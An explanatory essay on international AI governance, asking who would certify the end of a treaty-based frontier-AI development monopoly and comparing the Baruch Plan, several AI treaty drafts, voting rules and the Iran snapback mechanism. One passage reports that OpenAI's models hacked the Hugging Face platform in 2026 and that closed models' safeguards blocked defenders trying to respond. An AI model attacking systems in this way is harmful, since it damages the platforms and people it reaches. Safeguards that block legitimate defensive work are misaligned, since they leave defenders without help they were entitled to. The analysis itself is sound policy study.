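# Who Decides When an International AI Development Monopoly Ends?

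## What does it mean to certify the end of an AI development monopoly?

An international AI development monopoly is a proposed arrangement in which a consortium of member states, created by treaty, would build the world's most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, while the law barred everyone else from doing so. Exclusivity is the consortium's sole right to develop frontier AI. The opening is the moment when exclusivity ends and outsiders may develop frontier AI too. The certifier is the person or body whose formal finding or decision brings about the opening.

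Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give a full outline of such a body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly software that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) They want a single, highly secure facility and a moratorium on large training runs everywhere else. They suggest a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations for training, the computation that produces a model. Governments would require cloud-computing companies to refuse larger runs, and would later track and control the specialised chips as well. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would stay legal. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power, so Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium to lower the limit over time. The monopoly could therefore grow to cover much more than it did at the start.

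The case for exclusivity rests on timing and competition. An auditor who inspects a finished model may arrive too late if the model can gain dangerous abilities during training. Safer designs also cost more or do less, so the unsafe product wins in a race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes companies that wish, or claim to wish, to slow down but cannot because a rival would overtake them. A single project would have no rival. But a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, weakens the claim that companies are stuck in a race. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

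Finke observes that most proposals to limit AI development treat the limits as temporary, because broad restrictions give up the technology's benefits along with its dangers. A few writers would permanently ban certain capabilities. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a monopoly also has its own drawback, since one central laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many independent research groups. Yet they give no date for the monopoly's end and name no one to certify it. Their consortium would move on to general-purpose systems once its earlier ones are "deemed to be sufficiently safe", but they don't say who would make that judgment.

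Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mostly regulate how one dissatisfied state may leave.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No such consortium exists. Companies compete to build frontier AI, and so do the United States and China. The two governments have agreed on little.

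In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The same week, Roytburg reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a channel for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that touch national security. At the summit that followed, the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in the words of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

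Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. A day later Trump announced that the two of them "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), compares this remark with the Chinese record, which is much less detailed. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for coordination on AI safety but doesn't mention guardrails. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent gave one detail, that both leaders accept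 that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

None of this addresses who may build frontier AI, which is the one thing a monopoly has to settle. The closest new institution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched with 29 countries in July 2026, but China pitched it as a way to share AI rather than leave it to a few companies. Evidence about how to end a monopoly therefore has to come from draft treaties, voting theory, and institutions that have made comparable decisions about other dangers.

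### Five acts of certification

"Declaring AI safe" requires five separate tasks, and a treaty can assign each to a different body.

Someone has to write the condition for ending the monopoly. Finke discusses a treaty that caps computing power rather than one that creates a monopoly, and uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that loosens or ends the limits once it is met. A good condition is accurate, meaning it tracks the real level of risk, and verifiable, meaning everyone can tell when it has been met. These two aims conflict. A calendar date is perfectly verifiable but carries no information about risk. A condition such as "outsiders can now develop AI safely" addresses the risk directly, but the parties would have to argue about whether it is true. The more accurate the condition, the more power goes to whoever interprets it. Finke would have a new organisation propose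 the conditions and the signatories accept or reject them, so that no single body could make them too lax or too strict.

Certification also requires establishing the facts, and whoever chooses the test can strongly influence the result. Finke recounts a case in which researchers paid testers to spend a fixed amount of time trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. Over 3,000 hours of work, the testers succeeded in many individual cases, but no single tester succeeded in all ten. The researchers then put the system on the open internet as a public challenge, and within five days several people had found ways to break all ten. If the treaty condition had been "no tester breaks all ten cases", the system would have passed in the closed trial and failed in the open one.

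No test will ever bring the risk to zero, so judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable is another separate task. A fact-finder can report how large the risk is, but whether people should accept it depends on what they stand to gain, how willing they are to take risks, and who would get hurt.

The binding decision is the act that changes the law. Until it is made, outsiders who train a frontier model are breaking the treaty, even if the scientific reports are favorable. A treaty may make the decision automatic once a panel reports, or let governments ignore the panel. It may also combine several acts. If relaxation depends on an expert council's approval, an option Finke considers, the council finds the facts, judges the risk and in effect makes the decision.

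The last step is review, in which another body checks whether the certifier followed the rules or whether the decision still fits the evidence. Review works best before the opening takes effect. According to Finke's figures, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. If a court needed two years to find a fault in the procedure, outsiders would have built their systems long before it ruled.

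Splitting the acts among different bodies keeps any one of them from controlling the whole outcome. It also creates more opportunities to stall and lets each body blame the next when things go wrong.

### A correct finding and a disputed decision

Suppose a treaty ends exclusivity once the risk from outside development is "acceptably low". After a year of study, a scientific panel puts the chance that ending exclusivity would cause a global catastrophe at one in a thousand. Suppose also that this estimate is exactly right and that every panel member believes it.

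Two members apply the same rule, which is to open if B > p × L, where B is the member's benefit from opening, L is its loss in a catastrophe, and p is the panel's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, 1/1,000. A state with a large chip industry estimates its loss at 500 times its benefit. Its expected loss is therefore half its benefit, and it votes to open. A state with no such industry expects the same loss from a catastrophe but only a tenth of the benefit. Its loss is 5,000 times its benefit, so its expected loss is five times its benefit, and it votes to stay closed. A third state accepts the catastrophe risk but expects mass unemployment, which nobody asked the panel to study.

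All three accept the panel's science. Finke expects real signatories to split along much the same lines, because they may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently, or be more or less cautious than the experts as a group. States that foresee being overruled might not sign. Better research can narrow a dispute about p, but it cannot settle what ratio of loss to benefit a government should tolerate. The negotiators could write a number into the treaty, say one in ten thousand, which would help the certifier a good deal. But the parties would then have to argue over that number during the negotiations, when they know least about the technology.

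### Opening too early and opening too late

A certifier can go wrong in two directions.

Ending the monopoly too early means allowing outside development while it is still dangerous. The harm falls on everybody, including people whose governments never joined and had no say. Hausenloy and colleagues think developing countries, which have little leverage over the big technology companies, are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems.

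Ending the monopoly too early may be impossible to undo, because knowledge can't be taken back once it has spread. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that if outsiders obtained a method that lets a small model match a larger one, they could use it to make the largest existing models much stronger. Restoring exclusivity would also require a new agreement from states whose companies had pulled ahead in the meantime, and those states would have the least reason to sign. If the error led to human extinction, one of the outcomes that advocates of limits have in mind, nobody would be left to correct it.

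Some early openings would be less final than that, because governments might respond to a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks by closing development again. Finke prefers to raise the limit on computing power gradually, so that errors could be noticed while they were still small. This method depends on danger growing in step with the limit, but Hausenloy and colleagues point out that current models often display unexpected abilities, some of them discovered only after millions of people had begun using the models.

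Opening too late means keeping the monopoly after the risks are under control. Companies shut out of the market, researchers with ideas the consortium does not want to pursue, and countries with no share in its output would bear most of the harm. Members would suffer less, because the MAGIC plan distributes the benefits among signatories. Governments already complain about being excluded by much milder measures. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned the Security Council against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology".

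Ending a monopoly late can also harm safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that staff had tried to defend the platform with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. This is a single incident, described by someone whose business is open models, but it is a concrete case of defenders needing a tool that someone else controlled.

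Ending the monopoly too late seems a milder error than ending it too early, because a certifier who wrongly refuses this year can agree next year, and the world loses only a year of benefits. This supports caution, but not refusing every time. Enough refusals in a row make the monopoly permanent, and Finke notes that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state, which would make it hard to dislodge. Members may also lose patience. Finke expects violations to become more likely when an agreement leaves states too little room to act on their own judgement. If a major power leaves the agreement and starts training, the monopoly ends without certification, possibly at the worst moment, so excessive delay can cause the premature ending it was meant to prevent.

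### Deadlock and pressure

Certifiers may also fail to reach a decision, in which case a default rule determines whether exclusivity continues or lapses. If the treaty has no end clause, exclusivity continues by default. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent, so the limits stay until the last one agrees. The opposite design is a fixed term that runs out unless the members vote to extend it. Developers who felt sure that the vote would fail could spend the final years preparing to expand, and lobbyists could time their campaigns to the renewal date. A deadlock therefore risks opening development too late if exclusivity continues by default, and too early if it lapses.

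How often deadlock occurs depends on how many members must agree. A veto lets one member block a decision alone. Negotiators can create one by accident. If the limits may end only after a particular state has joined a joint project, that state can keep them in force by staying out. A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds or three quarters. It protects the minority from a hasty majority, but it also lets the minority block a decision that most members support.

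The people who decide have interests of their own. They have a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose from a decision they are supposed to make impartially. For example, a panel member might own shares in a company that is waiting to enter the market. That person may still judge honestly. Capture is worse, because a captured decision-maker has come to serve those it is supposed to judge. This can happen without a bribe. A panel that gets all its data from the consortium and recruits from the consortium's staff may come to see things as the consortium does.

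A certifier would face pressure both to end the monopoly and to prolong it. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy the relaxation condition, whether or not doing so serves its purpose. Others might spend money to keep the limits in place after development had become safe. If the condition were a long period without AI accidents, they could even cause an accident. Rules that shield a certifier only from outside companies would leave it exposed to the consortium, whose budget and standing depend on the monopoly continuing.

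## What do existing proposals say about who decides?

The oldest detailed plan for an international monopoly on a dangerous technology was a 1946 plan for the atomic bomb. Within months, its sponsors ran into the problem of who should be the certifier.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for an International Atomic Development Authority to the twelve-state UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security and have the "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors under licence. Baruch thought a monopoly would make policing simpler, because anyone else caught doing dangerous work would plainly be breaking the law.

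Baruch gave no date or condition for ending the monopoly. His plan came closest to this in allowing the line between dangerous and harmless work to move, since he said it would need constant re-examination as discoveries came in. He expected the Authority to draw that line because he thought only the best-informed agency could tell the two apart. Since the Authority would also have held the monopoly, it would have judged how much of the field to keep for itself.

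Negotiators did discuss one technical condition for letting countries do more on their own: denaturing, a treatment meant to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs. The commission's first two reports left room for national projects with denatured fuel if the process proved feasible. Some scientists had thought a breakthrough was close, but according to a study for the U.S. Congress in the early 1970s, nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice 25 years later. If the plan had come into force with denaturing as its condition, countries would still have been waiting.

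The 1946 debate was about how to enter the monopoly, but it raised the same question of who declares a step complete. The General Assembly had told the commission to work in separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. Baruch said the Authority's charter should either fix the stages of the transition or set out a way of moving between them, but he didn't name anyone to declare a stage finished. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an "adequate system for control" was working. Since it held the bombs, it would in practice have judged what was adequate. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), the American study behind Baruch's plan, had already tied each step to safeguards.

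The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. It proposed that Washington disarm before any form of the Authority existed, knowing that the Americans would refuse, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Stalin was close to having a bomb and would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage even briefly. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that the Americans were demobilising their conventional forces while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and that they refused to give up the bomb without controls.

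A neutral judge might have helped, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how it would vote. Baruch's objection to the veto was fairly narrow, in that he wanted to stop great powers from shielding violators from punishment. Mexico's representative went further and proposed that no government could veto the Authority's performance of its treaty duties. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that the working committee could not agree on this wording and passed it on as a disputed point. If the charter had also made the Authority responsible for declaring stages complete, Mexico's rule would have stopped any single state from blocking that declaration. But a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the Soviet complaint that the United States could always count on a voting majority. Moscow therefore saw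 majority rule as American control, and requiring unanimity would have given Moscow the veto that Washington feared.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan had failed by early 1947. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that during the war two American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. No one certified its end, and diplomats were still arguing about the order of the steps toward international control.

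### Conditions without a judge

The Multinational AGI Consortium plan is the AI proposal closest to Baruch's, and it names no certifier either. Hausenloy and colleagues describe several safety decisions. The consortium would start with provably safe models that match existing ones, then gradually make them more capable. If it could not prove that they were safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Someone would have to check scientific results for safety risks before release, and vet research before sharing it even with member countries. These decisions all concern what the consortium itself may build or publish, and the plan does not address whether outsiders may start building.

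If nobody decides, exclusivity continues. National bans may also outlast the treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues think that the United States and a small group of other countries might ban large training runs at home before any treaty exists, and that the treaty could grow out of those bans. Ending the treaty would not repeal the national laws, so a legislature could keep its own companies out of the field long after the consortium had lost its monopoly. The paper is only a sketch and explicitly leaves the legislative details to others, but anyone who turns it into law will have to address the national bans as well as the treaty.

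The best-known public demand for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, includes conditions for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the statement in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full wording, under which the ban should not end before there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

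Neither condition specifies who decides whether it has been met. For the scientific one, somebody would have to choose which scientists count and how much dissent a "broad" consensus can contain, and those choices could determine the result. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best ways to reduce them, but expects that a survey today would give contradictory answers and no clear majority.

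Public buy-in is harder still to establish, because a poll, a referendum and a vote in parliament could each produce a different result. Finke notes that most countries have little data on what people think about limiting AI. The statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree, so it wouldn't settle what to do if Americans favoured lifting the ban and Indians opposed it.

Another gap is that the two conditions are necessary for ending the ban but not sufficient, so a government could accept that scientists and the public were satisfied and still keep it. This is forgivable in a single sentence written to collect signatures from people who agree on little else, but it would be a serious fault in a treaty.

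### Who could loosen the limits under the MIRI draft?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, sets out such a prohibition as a full draft treaty with fifteen articles and commentary. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. It would halt frontier development everywhere, so it creates no monopoly at first. But one suggested condition for lifting the halt is a globally monitored AI project, which could lead to a monopoly later.

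Article III gives power to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council needs consensus for any active decision, and without it nothing changes. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. The Council appoints its Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall that person. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

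Ordinarily, the technical body would propose a higher limit, but it is not quite clear whether the Executive Council must then approve it. Article XIV lets the technical body change definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which suggests that a change stands unless a member objects. But in the commentary, Scher and colleagues write that relaxing the thresholds takes consensus on the Council. The difference matters if one government is slow or undecided, because its silence would let the change stand under the first reading but block it under the second. Under both readings, the United States and China can each block the change.

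The Director-General can also change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Council approves it for longer. Scher and colleagues presumably had tighter limits in mind, but the article doesn't rule out looser ones. They estimate that sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, need around a week for 10^22 operations. At that rate, if the limits were loosened enough, a data centre with 10,000 of them could do about 27 times the normally banned amount of training within the thirty days, and the finished model would still exist after the change expired.

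However, a rogue Director-General could not open up AI development alone. Article IV requires written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically at the site, before any training run above 10^22 operations. Either country could therefore still refuse individual runs even if someone raised the upper limit overnight.

The limits seem most likely to loosen through exemptions. The technical body can exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations, and an exemption may allow training above the ban's threshold. Council members can also veto exemptions, but they would be voting on a cancer model or a self-driving car, which is much easier to accept than a declaration that advanced AI is safe. Enough exemptions would effectively lift the limits without anyone certifying that advanced AI is safe.

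Ending the central ban on superintelligence would require an amendment, which takes effect as soon as the Council agrees. Other parties can send recommendations, which the Council can ignore, and they can attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues say amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but under their draft two governments would be enough. They defend the small Council by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to consent. They also expect that other powerful states may join the Council, and each new member would also have a veto.

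The conditions for lifting the restrictions appear only in the explanatory text. They may include:

- a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over several years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

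World leaders could add other conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. The list omits the public buy-in that the 2025 statement called for. None of these conditions are in the articles, so the Council could end or keep the ban regardless of which conditions are met. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues outline six stages from today's diplomacy to superintelligence, in the last of which "the world" puts the solutions into effect. They assign no body to decide whether the solutions are good enough.

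If the US and Chinese governments deadlock, all the restrictions stay in place. The treaty has unlimited duration, and a state that left after giving twelve months' notice would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues chose these terms deliberately, because they think the alignment problem could take decades to solve. Their draft is the clearest of any AI text in giving the decision to those two governments, but it offers much less guidance on how they should know when to lift the restrictions.

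### Clocks and deadlines

A treaty can also force a decision by setting a date. In Finke's survey of seven treaties and one treaty pair, several run for a fixed period, although none has criteria for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), between the United States and the Soviet Union, was to last fifteen years, with an option to extend it for five. The Washington Naval Treaty had a minimum term of around fourteen years. After that, any party could end it for everyone with two years' notice and without giving a reason.

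Two nuclear treaties had end dates that guaranteed a decision or a lapse, but not that either would depend on the level of risk. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. New START, which capped American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in early 2021, but the two countries extended it for five years only days beforehand. Russia later announced that it was suspending its participation, and the treaty has since lapsed. Nobody certified in either case that the danger had passed.

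Finke still recommends an agreement with an initial term of five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to accept them, although Finke would consider letting a chosen group of signatories accept on behalf of all if unanimity looked hopeless. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

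Under the proposal, the new organisation would both draft the conditions and determine whether they had been satisfied. The parties' right to reject its proposals is a real check, but they would use it before the organisation had judged whether any condition was met. Once they had accepted a condition such as "adequate protection against misuse", the organisation would interpret its own wording, which would give it a reason to draft loosely.

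Finke also grades different types of condition. He rates progress in preparedness, meaning both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, high on accuracy and medium on verifiability. He gives no grade on either measure to his own choice, letting a later body write the condition, because there is no condition to grade yet. Waiting to write it may be sensible when nobody knows what the right test is. His model, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, also postponed the hard part, but it left the restrictions themselves for later, whereas his treaty would restrict AI from the start.

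The default favours opening, because the term ends after five years and the limits survive only if the parties agree on the conditions or on an extension. A state whose companies were eager to start could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the term to end. Finke doesn't say whether the parties could extend the agreement a second time, so a dispute that lasted beyond the seventh year might also end the agreement.

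The philosopher William MacAskill instead ties the deadline to the development of AGI. His draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would create an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite consortium, under interim arrangements. "Definitive arrangements" must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. An expert committee would decide, "if necessary", when AGI had arrived.

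That committee would certify that AI had reached a certain capability, not that it was safe. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant human experts. A member could dispute that AI had met this definition by pointing to a trade in which people were still cheaper. Suppose most experts think AGI arrived in 2032, which puts the deadline in 2037. A government that benefits from the interim arrangement could gain two more years by persuading the committee that AGI arrived in 2034. The fixed date of 2045 limits such delays, but it only matters if AGI arrives after 2040. MacAskill also doesn't say who appoints the committee or who decides whether it is necessary.

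He also doesn't say who makes the definitive arrangements, which might end the monopoly, renew it or replace it with something else. Amending the treaty takes two thirds of the vote share, so adopting the new arrangements presumably would too. The draft has no rule for whether the interim treaty would lapse or carry on if the members missed the deadline.

Outside development could start long before then. Under MacAskill's proposal, members may not train models above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit, unless the organisation approves and can check that the model won't be able to meaningfully automate AI research. The organisation may also change the limit. His list of major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes, includes publishing a finished model's weights (the numbers that make it work) but not changing the training limit. An ordinary majority could therefore raise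 the limit, and the United States would have a majority by itself. So it would be harder to give outsiders a copy of an existing model than to let them build a new one. This may well be an oversight, as MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. A drafter who wanted to prevent an early opening would have to add changes to the training limit to the list.

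The table compares the six texts. "Nobody named" means that the text requires a decision without assigning it to anyone.

| Text | Who writes the condition for opening? | Who decides? | What if nobody decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No condition for ending the monopoly; the charter would fix the stages of transition or a way to move between them | Nobody named for the stages; the Authority would draw the line between dangerous and harmless work | The monopoly continues |
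| Consortium plan, Hausenloy and colleagues | Nobody | Nobody | Exclusivity continues |
| Superintelligence statement, Future of Life Institute | The statement sets two: scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | The ban continues |
| MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues | The commentary suggests conditions; world leaders may add more | The United States and China, by consensus | The limits continue |
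| Five-year agreement, Finke | A new organisation proposes, the parties accept | The same organisation judges whether the conditions are met | The limits lapse after five years, or after seven if the parties agree to an extension |
| MacAskill's draft treaty, Forethought | No condition, only a deadline for new arrangements | An expert committee dates AGI if necessary; nobody named for the new arrangements | Unclear |

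## What happens if member states must agree by vote?

The simplest way to fill the gap in these proposals is to let the consortium's members vote on the opening. Assume for now that each state has one vote, however much it pays in. Unanimity means every member must approve, a simple majority means more than half must, and a supermajority rule sets a threshold between the two.

### Nine states vote on an opening

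Suppose nine member states study the evidence and vote on whether to end exclusivity. If outside development is safe, each state approves with probability 0.9. If it is unsafe, each approves by mistake with probability 0.3. The states vote independently, so one government's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Under unanimity, the chance that a safe opening passes is 0.9^9, or 39%, so nine fairly competent governments would refuse a safe opening more often than not. The chance that they pass an unsafe one is 0.3^9, or about one in 50,000.

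For lower thresholds, the chance of exactly k approvals is C(9,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(9−k). Here p is the chance that each state approves, and C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k states out of nine. Adding up every result that passes gives these figures:

| Votes needed to open | Opens when safe | Opens when unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 99.2% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 94.7% | 0.4% |
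| 8 of 9 | 77.5% | 0.04% |
| 9 of 9 | 38.7% | 0.002% |

A simple majority looks worse here than requiring six of nine votes, because it gains less than one percentage point in safe cases and nearly quadruples unsafe openings.

The choice among the higher thresholds depends on how much worse a mistaken opening is than a mistaken refusal. If safe and unsafe cases are equally likely before the vote, requiring seven votes instead of six is worthwhile when a mistaken opening is more than about twice as bad. Moving from seven to eight is worthwhile when it is more than about 45 times as bad, and moving from eight to nine when it is more than about 940 times as bad. Someone who thinks that an early opening could kill everybody, while a refusal means losing a year of benefits, might well accept even that last ratio.

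Members can also vote again. If they voted once a year and made fresh, independent judgments each time, then within five years unanimity would pass a safe opening in 91% of cases, and a simple majority would pass an unsafe one in 41%. Repeated voting therefore favours high thresholds, but the 91% is surely too high, because a government that refuses one year for a lasting reason will refuse the next year too.

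### When states make the same mistake

Real governments don't judge independently. They would probably read the same scientific report, and if it were wrong, many of them would make the same mistake.

Suppose that in one unsafe case out of ten, the report makes the opening look safe, and each state approves with probability 0.9. In the other nine cases, each approves with probability 0.23, so the average stays at 0.3 and each government is no worse at judging than before. Yet under unanimity, 3.9% of unsafe openings now pass, roughly 2,000 times as many as before. The figure is 10.5% if six of nine states must approve and 13.3% under a simple majority. Requiring more approvals is still safer, but much of the apparent protection came from assuming that the nine governments would judge independently.

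Shared interests can distort the result further. Suppose that four of the nine states have large chip industries and always vote to open, while the other five judge as in the original example. A simple majority then needs only one more vote, so it passes 83% of unsafe openings. A six-of-nine rule passes 47%. A unanimity rule passes only 0.2%, because all five other states must still approve.

If four of the nine member states profit from the monopoly and always vote no, a rule requiring six votes can never approve an opening, however safe. If only one state always votes no, the six-vote rule would still approve 96% of safe openings, but a unanimity rule would keep exclusivity in place forever.

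A member state that votes against ending the monopoly might have no objection to ending it. It might want something else, such as a trade concession, and know that the other members need its vote.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar problem for AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. In their basic design, a small group of "approvers", mostly major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. They point out that a new restriction therefore passes only if the most risk-tolerant approver accepts it. An opening would loosen the rules, so under the same requirement it would pass only if the most cautious member accepted it.

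Aarne and Petrie also consider a supermajority, but doubt that major states would accept one. A state that could not block a change alone would fear that the others might act together against it, for example by throttling the type of chip it mostly uses or forcing it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect such states to negotiate what amounts to a veto. If a change needs six of nine votes, blocking it takes four, and the United States and China would have only one vote each. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives both countries a veto.

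Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might still accept being outvoted if they were unsure who would end up in the minority, since a supermajority could also restrain a member that grew too powerful. This seems more plausible for middle-sized countries than for the two leaders, who can guess quite well whom the others would want to restrain.

### Reversing the default

In these examples, exclusivity continued when a vote failed. Suppose instead that it lapses on a fixed date unless all nine members vote to renew it. In an unsafe case, each state correctly votes to renew with probability 0.7. The chance that all nine do so is 0.7^9, or about 4%, so exclusivity lapses in about 96% of unsafe cases.

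The nine governments and their ability to judge risk are the same as before, but a single veto can now force an opening rather than block one. As a result, they allow an unsafe opening almost every time, up from about once in 50,000 cases.

The default matters less as the threshold falls. Exclusivity ends in 27% of unsafe cases if renewing it takes six of nine votes, compared with 2.5% if ending it takes six. With a simple majority, the figure is 9.9% under either default, because when all nine states vote, one side must have at least five votes. Abstentions would make the default matter again, since a missing vote helps the default outcome.

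A reverse veto is the power to end a measure by blocking its renewal, or to keep it by blocking its repeal. The power to block repeal is common wherever a restriction has no end date, and it doesn't always require a formal veto. For example, just over a quarter of the votes can keep the ban on commercial whaling in place.

Aarne and Petrie found the first kind in their own design. Each version of their chip rules would expire after, say, three months, so owners would have to install the latest one. If the approvers could not agree on the next version, the chips would lock down. Any approver could therefore demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips.

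Their remedy is to use two thresholds. All the approvers must agree to change the rules, but a majority, or even a single approver, can extend the existing ones. A consortium could likewise require a large supermajority to end exclusivity but only a few members to renew it. If any three of the nine members could renew exclusivity, it would lapse only when seven refused, so the odds of it ending would be the same as if ending it required seven votes.

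Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto, on the grounds that technology this dangerous should advance only with the consent of every major party. They think this would be more practical if the lockdown applied only to chips for research and development, while chips already running useful systems continued under a basic set of rules. Otherwise a diplomatic quarrel could shut down critical services, and governments would face enormous pressure to sign any deal.

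### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council has used both defaults in the same dispute. A resolution needs votes from nine of its fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent members. When sanctions have no end date, any permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing a proposal to lift them.

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. If Iran later broke the deal, the UN Security Council would normally have had to vote on new sanctions, which Russia or China could veto. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) explains that Resolution 2231 avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the relief instead. Any country in the deal could notify the Council that it believed there was "significant non-performance". The Council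 then had thirty days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. If nobody proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the resolution failed, whether by a veto or for lack of votes, the old sanctions came back automatically.

Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". Russia and China agreed to it in advance by joining the unanimous vote for Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

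France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism in August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had held a veto.

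If the same fifteen governments had voted on whether to bring the sanctions back, the nine opponents of relief would have been just enough to pass the resolution, but Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed it. Sanctions returned because the Council had agreed ten years earlier to vote on whether to continue relief, not on whether to restore sanctions.

A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The Russian representative then told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have been back in force since 27 September 2025. But the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports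 that in June 2026 the permanent members were still arguing about whether the sanctions existed, and that the United States complained that two members were blocking a report from the sanctions committee.

Part of the trouble is that the mechanism had no neutral judge. Britain held that a participant's notification was enough to start the countdown, but people had already disagreed about who counted as a participant. Sievers and Daws describe how, in January 2020, the former American national security adviser John Bolton argued that the United States could still use the mechanism after leaving the deal in 2018, while the Europeans disagreed. An automatic default makes a final vote unnecessary, but states still have to accept that the process was started properly.

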